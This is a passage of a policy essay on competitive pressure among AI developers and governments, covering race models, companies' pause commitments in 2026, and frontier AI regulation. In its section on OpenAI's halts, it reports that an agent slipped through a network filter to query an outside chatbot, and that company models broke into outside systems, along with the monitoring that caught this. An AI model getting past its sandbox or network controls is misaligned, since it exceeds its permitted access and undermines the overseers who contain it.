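*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that every precaution slows a team down. Some clearly do. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and loses customers to a less cautious competitor. They add that much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, so a company may invest too little in preventing it even without a race.

But customers also want models that do as they are told. The blogger thezvi argues that, from a purely selfish point of view, AI companies are "massively underinvesting" in alignment and safety, and that more of this work would increase sales. If so, companies could become a good deal safer without falling behind in the race. Beyond some point they would still face a trade-off, and precautions against a rare catastrophe are probably harder to sell than a model that follows instructions.

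More money may also help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always speeds up AGI. They also find that it makes AGI safer when there are few enough companies, because each can afford to spend more on both speed and safety, but more dangerous when there are many.

Requiring companies to devote more compute to safety reduces the danger less than one might hope if they can still choose their speed. In Gan's model, raising every laboratory's share of compute for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The laboratories respond to the lower danger by racing faster, and put all their remaining compute into research. A common rule on speed would lower the chance to 6% without any extra compute for safety.

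### When rivals can react

Companies face this choice repeatedly. They release models every few months and watch one another, so each can reward restraint or punish a breach. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma above over and over, each pacing until the other races and then racing forever. A gets 3 every round if it paces, or 4 once and 1 in every later round if it races. Pacing is better as long as A values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. If B needs two rounds to notice the breach, A gets 4 twice, so it must value the next round at least about 58% as much as the present one for pacing to be better. Repetition can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, but slow detection makes this harder.

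Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work this out for two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate of its own. When the more advanced company gets ahead of it, both companies run a risk of disaster, which would end their profits. The result depends on how great that risk is:

- If it is low, both companies race, and neither can gain by sticking to a safe pace.
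- If it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable. Each company races if it expects the other to race, and they could pace together instead.
- If it is high, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

The boundaries of the intermediate range of risk depend on three quantities: how fast a company's profit grows with its own capability (a), how fast it shrinks with its rival's capability (b), and the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed (g). The range runs from (1 − g) × (a − b) to (1 − g) × a. In one of the paper's examples, a is 2, b is 1 and g is one half, so the range is 0.5 to 1, and the risk is 0.9. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, earns about 1.5% less than one that races from the start. This small loss is enough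 to keep both companies racing when they would prefer to pace.

Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which makes pacing easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a company that develops a model internally can build a lead before its rival sees the model and responds. In the intermediate range, pacing can be sustained only if the delay before the rival sees the model is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues find, by contrast, that information makes a race more dangerous, but in their model each team chooses its safety level only once. A team can use what it knows about a rival to decide how much risk to take, but it cannot reward the rival's restraint. Transparency looks much more useful if companies can respond to what they learn.

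Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies agree on the size of the risk, but people disagree about it a great deal. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told followers in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A company whose managers thought the chance was close to zero would see little reason to slow down, even if its rival offered to.

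Experiments offer some evidence of how people behave in such races. In the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move takes a company forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half, but unsafe moves raise the chance that the winner suffers a setback at the end. Human players' choices varied more than those of frontier AI models, which tended towards extreme strategies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' choices depended on their position in the race and on what their opponent did. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the risk in their game fell on individual players rather than on everyone. Still, if people who fall behind take more chances, a cautious leader has to worry about the least cautious company that could catch up.

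### When one mistaken judgement is enough

Even if every developer wanted only what was best for the world and none cared about winning, someone might still release a dangerous model, because it takes only one developer to publish the weights. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When many people can each take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens.

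If n developers could each release a dangerous model, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe, then each holds back with probability 1 − p. If their errors are independent, all n hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them releases the model is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5%, that chance is about 23% with five developers, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty.

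Bostrom and colleagues give the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did. He expected that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they ruined large areas of farmland.

Assuming that errors are independent probably makes the problem look worse than it is. AI developers read much of the same research and use similar tests, so they will often be right or wrong together. If they always agreed, the chance of a mistaken release would stay at 5% however many developers there were. But they face this decision again with each new model. By the same formula, a single developer that judged ten dangerous models, with a 5% chance of error each time, would have a 40% chance of releasing at least one. Putting one body in charge would leave fewer people who could make the mistake, but that body would still need good judgement.

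The paper proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, or each can consider what it would mean if everyone else had studied the same question and decided not to act. In the paper's worked example, a lone decision-maker should go ahead if the estimated benefit is above zero, but each of four decision-makers should wait for an estimate one standard deviation (the typical size of an error) above zero. The principle needs no central authority, but it depends on developers putting the common good first, and a developer that also wants to win has a reason to trust its own optimistic estimate.

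Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem. A single mistaken refusal can block a good treaty, much as one permanent member can veto a resolution of the UN Security Council. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends acting without others' consent. Letting developers act alone does make beneficial releases more likely. If five developers decide independently and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a useful model, the chance that all five reject it is about three in ten million. Independent decisions are therefore an advantage when most releases are good and people can undo the bad ones. Open weights are a hard case because nobody can recall them.

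### Is there really a race?

The race models all assume that each competitor wants to win, but some critics doubt that China does. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American technology companies and investors promoted the idea of a race with China because it helped them win government contracts and resist regulation. It cites a *New Yorker* report that OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner published an influential essay calling for a huge build-up of computing power to beat China, and soon afterwards launched a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

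A claim can be true even if people profit from it, so the evidence about China itself is the stronger part of the argument. An article in Transformer points out that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. Beijing also hasn't gathered the country's compute into one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is writing a paper on the subject with the article's author, calls the race for a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction".

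Other critics accept more of the usual account. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, agrees that the competition is real but questions whether finishing first would bring a permanent advantage. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge essay collection, challenges the idea that one country's gain must be the other's loss.

The evidence about Chinese policy is good reason to doubt that Beijing is running a crash programme to build superintelligence, but it doesn't show that there is no race. As Transformer acknowledges, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, although they have spent far less than their American rivals. American companies would also compete with each other without China. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, blamed a race between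 Anthropic and OpenAI.

The critics' argument matters most if Washington and Beijing are in an assurance game, where American officials' beliefs about China could decide the outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice for the United States whether or not those beliefs were right. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". If he is wrong about that, the United States may be racing against a country that would have been willing to slow down, and giving it a reason not to.

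## Do AI companies hold back when their rivals do not?

If the race models are roughly right, a company with close rivals will take fewer precautions than it would like, and it will first give up the ones that put it at the greatest disadvantage. Four episodes from 2026 provide a rough test of this prediction. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, OpenAI halted training twice, Anthropic kept a powerful model from the public, and Moonshot removed hacking material from a model's training data.

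### What companies promise, and when they can relax

A company's safety framework typically lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will have ready before its models acquire those capabilities. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls these frameworks a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the European Union.

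All three leading developers have made their promises depend partly on what others do.

| Developer | Framework | What it provides for if rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 version | Firm promises to delay apply only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | OpenAI may relax its requirements, but has to acknowledge this publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
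| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 version | Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

Google has revised its framework since then, and OpenAI began rewriting its own in August 2026. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. METR, an AI evaluator, had catalogued frameworks from twelve developers by the end of 2025, but none of them came from the four Chinese companies near the frontier.

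OpenAI wrote in 2025 that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Clauses like this have a sensible reason behind them. If anyone can already download a model that is good at hacking, a second company that withholds the same ability protects few people and loses customers.

The least careful company can set the standard for the rest. Suppose ten developers promise the same strict safeguards, but each may relax them if a rival doesn't adopt them. Once one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, the other nine can follow, each arguing correctly that its own release adds little to the existing danger. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would slow this decline in safeguards, but its minimum would still depend on what the rival does.

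In a footnote to its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. If it lowered them, it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. Two companies with a clause like this could each lower their safeguards only because each expected the other to.

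Open-weight models could also trigger such clauses routinely. They trail frontier models by about half a year in dangerous skills, and users can remove most of the safeguards on them. Read literally, a clause like OpenAI's might therefore hold a company to its own standard for only about six months.

Companies have less freedom to relax their safety practices where the law sets a minimum. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet such minimums, it kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. A careless rival can put those extra practices at risk, because the law does not require them.

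### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer. Under the more detailed May 2025 version, if a model in training became capable enough to need stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. If it could not make a finished model safe enough even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights. But the policy already included the footnote about rivals, so the promise was never unconditional.

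Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains the promise. Anthropic blamed a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and the responsible ones could no longer do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

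The policy now separates what Anthropic expects to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
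- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one serious competitor is careless. The first would not have applied in November, when Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted about a week, and the second does not apply if even one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company goes a little further and says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the promises don't cover.

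Anthropic has a reasonable case, since a company that expects to break a promise does better to withdraw it openly, and a pause by one company might not have achieved much. In Gan's race model, when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down by less. Anthropic also took on new duties that don't depend on what other companies do. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some cases outside reviewers examine an almost unredacted copy and publish their disagreements. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to demand such a review. Anthropic also argues that third parties should decide which developers have to show that their systems are safe, and whether the evidence is good enough, an arrangement that would bind Anthropic too.

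Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word and some now consider all such commitments worthless. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

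Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause, those with weak protections will set the pace. Even if Anthropic is sincere, this justifies continuing only if the company that continues is more careful than its rivals, and every developer can believe that about itself. OpenAI or Google could use the same argument to justify never pausing.

The timing is also a reason for suspicion. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. The company said this threshold required a written argument about the risks, which it supplied, rather than an automatic pause. But a promise to pause is easy to make while the dangerous capabilities are years away, and by February they were no longer that far off.

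Anthropic gave competition as a reason for the change, so the episode fits the race models well. It is harder to judge how much the change reduced safety, because Anthropic had apparently never had to pause under the old policy while its rivals went ahead.

### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI's decision to pause some development in August 2026 suggests that a company's own safety framework can sometimes bind it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development at that threshold, and this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI stopped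 internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

Besides the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, new security standards brought what OpenAI called "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company wrote that many Astra training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covered. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also decided to rewrite the framework that had required the pause. OpenAI presented the rewrite as an extension of the old rules.

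The delays don't seem to have done OpenAI lasting harm. By October, GPT-6 Astra was public and shared first place on Epoch AI's capability index with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

A smaller breach led to the second halt. On 20 September an agent meant to search an offline copy of the web found a gap in a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the run. These timings come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

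OpenAI dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October, but the company initially stopped only the affected run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI said it had "subsequently decided to pause all other training" of its most capable models, along with evaluation and any use of them with tools. Condon reports that this wider decision came hours after a disclosure on 25 September, so the full halt probably lasted about six days.

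OpenAI made some lasting changes. It added two independent barriers between its training systems and the internet, and it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

OpenAI's rivals don't seem to have stopped when it paused training. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed security incidents that summer, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), and in Meta's case a model in development had hacked an outside system. But Google gave selected partners its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training.

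OpenAI deserves credit for stopping, but neither halt was quite the sacrifice that the race models describe. OpenAI's AI models had broken out of the company's own systems. Continuing could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and harsher laws, and members of Congress were already pushing for an AI kill switch. A company with no rivals might well have stopped for the same reasons.

### A model withheld and a model trimmed

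In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to give the public access to the first version of Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. It gave access to selected organisations instead, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. The restriction has since become a two-tier system. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

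This probably cost Anthropic some sales, but not all of them, because it could charge approved customers from the start. OpenAI similarly reserves its strongest abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences for vetted users, through its Daybreak and Rosalind programmes, as 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI may have arrived at the idea independently, but restricted access is still the best example here of rivals taking the same precaution.

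The precaution works less well once an open-weight developer catches up. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's cyber tests within about five months.

Moonshot had taken its own precaution by removing cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

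Removing data makes particular sense for an open-weight model, because users can switch off a filter but have to supply missing knowledge themselves. Someone with enough hacking material could still do so by training the model further, and a published model that scores 81% is already good at hacking. It is too soon to know whether other Chinese developers will do the same.

### How much restraint is that?

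OpenAI's experience is evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, which holds that any company that slows down alone can never catch up. OpenAI stopped for two weeks, a long time in a field where a lead can last only a week, and was back in the lead within two months. But no company in these episodes stopped for months while its rivals pulled ahead.

We also can't estimate how common restraint is from four episodes in one year. Companies are more willing to announce precautions than shortcuts, so the sample probably overstates their restraint, although it would also miss a company that quietly decided not to train a model. We can't separate concern for the public from self-interest either, because every precaution here could also have protected the company's reputation or headed off regulation.

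A better test would be a company that stopped for several months because of a danger mainly to other people, without a recent scandal or pressure from lawmakers. None of these four cases meets that description. The companies accepted a few weeks' delay, some extra compute, some lost sales and a slightly lower test score. That is compatible with the race models, which predict too little care rather than none, but it doesn't confirm them, because a company that thought the risks were moderate might behave in much the same way.

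### Could companies agree to slow down together?

If one company's restraint achieves little, several could try to hold back together. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. However, each company sets its own thresholds, and the signatories have no way to punish a company that ignores its thresholds. Anthropic's February change appears to conflict with the spirit of that promise.

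The industry also has a standing body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Members work on safety research and agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This is useful, but the forum cannot order a member to stop training, and these six companies are all American.

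In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman go further and propose shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that they say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and that "this is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". OpenAI has separately promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and to argue for compatible international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that means slower progress.

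The proposal still lacks its most important details. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said where the first threshold lies or what evidence would be good enough. Someone would also have to review that evidence and have the power to require a pause. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supports independent auditors but adds that pacing AI does not mean stopping it.

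Competition law might also prevent a coordinated pause, as Felstead warns. The Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids those that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between OpenAI and Google to delay their next models would look a lot like an agreement to limit output. A safety motive might not make the pact legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would make buildings and other structures less safe.

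Regulators have reason to be wary of companies that cooperate in the name of safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled the case. AI developers could likewise use a joint standard to agree on weak safeguards or keep out smaller rivals.

The law still generally lets developers share safety research, warn one another about threats and write technical standards that each is free to adopt. Each can also decide on its own to slow down. Anthropic has tried something similar with its promises about competitors, which depend on what rivals do but don't require an agreement with them. Agreeing directly on release dates or pauses in training is legally riskier. Companies that want to do so can ask the Justice Department whether it would object, and Congress could grant an exemption.

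The US government could therefore remove the legal obstacle fairly easily. But companies would still be free not to join, and a pact among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would leave out Moonshot, which could catch up while they held back.

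## Why have governments been slow to bind AI developers?

Companies cannot opt out of a law the way they can leave a voluntary pact that starts to hurt them. Yet governments have passed few laws about how to build or release a frontier model. People who expect fragmentation to last attribute this to rivalry between countries. They argue that each government fears its own firms will fall behind if it binds them and other governments don't bind theirs. To test that explanation, we need to separate binding duties, which carry a legal penalty, from requests that a developer may refuse.

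| Jurisdiction | Binding duties on frontier developers | Voluntary arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No standing rules written for frontier models | Review before release, testing agreements, an accord signed in September 2026 |
| European Union | Documentation of general-purpose models, plus risk assessment, incident reports and security for the most powerful | A code of practice, as one way to comply |
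| United Kingdom | None written for frontier models | Testing by AISI |
| China | Security assessment and registration of public services, content rules, labels | A national framework on AI safety |

### The United States: from repeal to review

The US government once had binding rules for frontier developers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on them, as the law firm Linklaters notes. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to tell the government about the training run, the security of the weights and the results of its safety tests, but it did not need permission to train or release the model.

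President Trump revoked that order on taking office in January 2025. Days later he signed another that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to the text reproduced by the legal site CounselStack. The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025, with more than 90 federal actions on infrastructure, innovation and diplomacy. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, presented the plan as a way to win a global race, CIO Dive reported.

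The administration changed course in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had just withheld its Mythos model from the public, and concern about the model led to a new executive order, according to AFP's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (The Peninsula, 2026). On 5 May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the event. He told journalists that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to PBS.

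He signed a revised version on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a three-stage review. Officials first develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Finally, the government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as hospitals, banks and power network operators can use the model to strengthen their defences.

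The 30 days therefore come before release to selected partners, which may happen well before public release. The order also bars using this part to create any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new models. Developers can decline to participate without breaking any rule.

Officials finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline and briefed companies on 4 August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that participating developers must keep the model in a high-security environment during the review, limit their own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release, so the review seems unlikely to affect how companies train them.

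The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. It excludes open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. This is a large gap, because nobody can take back an open-weight release. Moonshot and Z.ai would probably not have volunteered for an American review anyway, but the exclusion also covers open-weight models from American companies.

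*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework's benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. The White House had still not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

On 29 September the White House obtained another set of promises, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence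 Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

### Europe: one law and one missing bill

The European Union has bound frontier developers more tightly than any other jurisdiction. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes a systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

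The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A controlling actor would need this power, among others, but the Commission has it only within the EU. The duties mostly apply to models on sale there, so the Commission couldn't stop OpenAI from training a model in Texas and using it internally.

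A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers must meet the underlying legal duties whether or not they sign. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer was among the original signatories.

The EU has also postponed a large part of the AI Act through a package of amendments known as the "digital omnibus". The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in May 2026. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, move from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, move from August 2027 to August 2028. The deal also added a ban on AI tools that make sexual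 images of people without their consent.

Critics can fairly cite the delay as evidence that Europe worries about competitiveness, but it did little for frontier developers. It mainly helps companies that build or use AI for particular high-risk purposes, while the duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates. The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

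In Britain, the Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the promise that July, but then delayed the legislation. British newspapers reported in early 2025 that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration. By early 2026, the government had not published a bill, and AISI still needed developers' agreement to test their closed models.

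### China's rules and what they leave out

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. They must also use lawfully obtained training data and prevent the service from producing banned content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's hidden data.

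In practice the registration works rather like a licence, and American developers face nothing comparable at federal level. But officials mainly check the content a service will show the Chinese public. The 2023 rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. They set no limit on training and don't require a developer to prove that a model can't help someone attack a power grid. China's national AI safety framework discusses misuse and loss of control, but companies are free to ignore its recommendations.

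China has also softened its rules. The first draft of the 2023 measures would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version instead required developers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it added the exemption for research. The government included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the plan for 2025.

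### Must safety rules give way to win the race?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He criticises the view that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Abiri accepts that countries compete and that national security is the goal, but asks whether deregulation serves it.

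He argues that the belief rests on three assumptions: that a country that moves faster will gain a durable lead, that rules slow innovation a great deal, and that the gain in speed makes the country safer overall. The argument for deregulation needs all three to be true. If rivals catch up anyway, for example, extra speed adds little security, even if rules do slow innovation a great deal.

Abiri disputes the first assumption by comparing American and Chinese systems, whose performance gap shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The 2% figure now understates the American lead, since the best Chinese model scored about a quarter lower than the American leaders on Artificial Analysis' newer, harder tests. But Abiri is right that the lead is short, because Chinese open-weight models are only about half a year behind in dangerous skills.

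But a short lead can also last, if the follower stays six months behind year after year. A rule's effect on that lead depends on what the rule delays. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and a review holds back every release by 30 days while work on the next model continues. The lead falls to about five months and stays there, because each model arrives a month late but the delays don't accumulate. The June review is of this kind. If a review instead stopped all training for a month, three times a year, the United States would lose three months of its lead every year and have none left after two years.

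The American lead also has causes that have little to do with light regulation. The United States has far more AI compute than China, partly because of American export controls, and a reporting duty wouldn't change that.

On the second assumption, Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. He draws much of his evidence from environmental policy, including a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. This evidence is suggestive, but power generation and car manufacturing are very different from frontier AI development.

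Other digital rules have burdened developers. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's data protection law took effect, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. Small developers probably suffered most, however, and frontier AI developers are large. OpenAI halted training twice in 2026 and still shared first place on Epoch AI's capability index in October. Europe had few frontier developers before the AI Act, so the law can't be the main reason it has few now. Reporting, testing and a short review seem likely to slow a handful of rich companies only modestly, though a long approval process could slow them more.

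The third assumption, that racing makes a country safer, is the hardest to test. Abiri identifies cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation as near-term dangers, biological weapons as a medium-term danger, and AI systems that nobody can control as a long-term danger. He argues that deregulation makes each of them worse. The events of 2026 support him on cyberattacks. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working attacks. The Trump administration itself began to review models because it feared what they could do to American networks.

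Being ahead has some security value, though, and Abiri gives it too little weight. Anthropic could offer Mythos to defenders first because no attacker yet had a comparable model. If a less careful developer had built such a model first and published the weights, defenders would have had no head start. And American rules can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a dangerous model. So speed can bring security if the leader uses the time to prepare. That is a reason to combine speed with safeguards, and it doesn't justify scrapping them.

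Abiri's case is strong against the general claim that any rule helps China, but it does less to justify particular rules, since a rule can be compatible with winning the race and still waste money.

### The case for light regulation

Uncertainty about AI's dangers and how to prevent them is a reason to oppose early regulation, even for people who don't care which country or company wins the AI race. Governments don't yet know which dangers are real, how large they are or which safeguards work, and experts disagree about all three. A legislature that acts now will probably regulate the wrong things.

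Compute thresholds show how quickly that can happen. Biden's reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, it would have covered xAI's Grok 4 but not OpenAI's GPT-5, although the two scored about the same. The EU's lower threshold would cover both but not Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which had a similar score. The European Commission can add models below the threshold, but it must first identify them.

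Mistakes in early rules are also hard to undo. Companies hire staff and build products around a rule, officials defend it, and a legislature needs time to change it. Even with the Commission in favour, the EU took about six months to agree to delay rules that lacked finished standards. A government that waits keeps its options open and learns from each new model. In the meantime, it can enforce existing laws. The June order, for instance, directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

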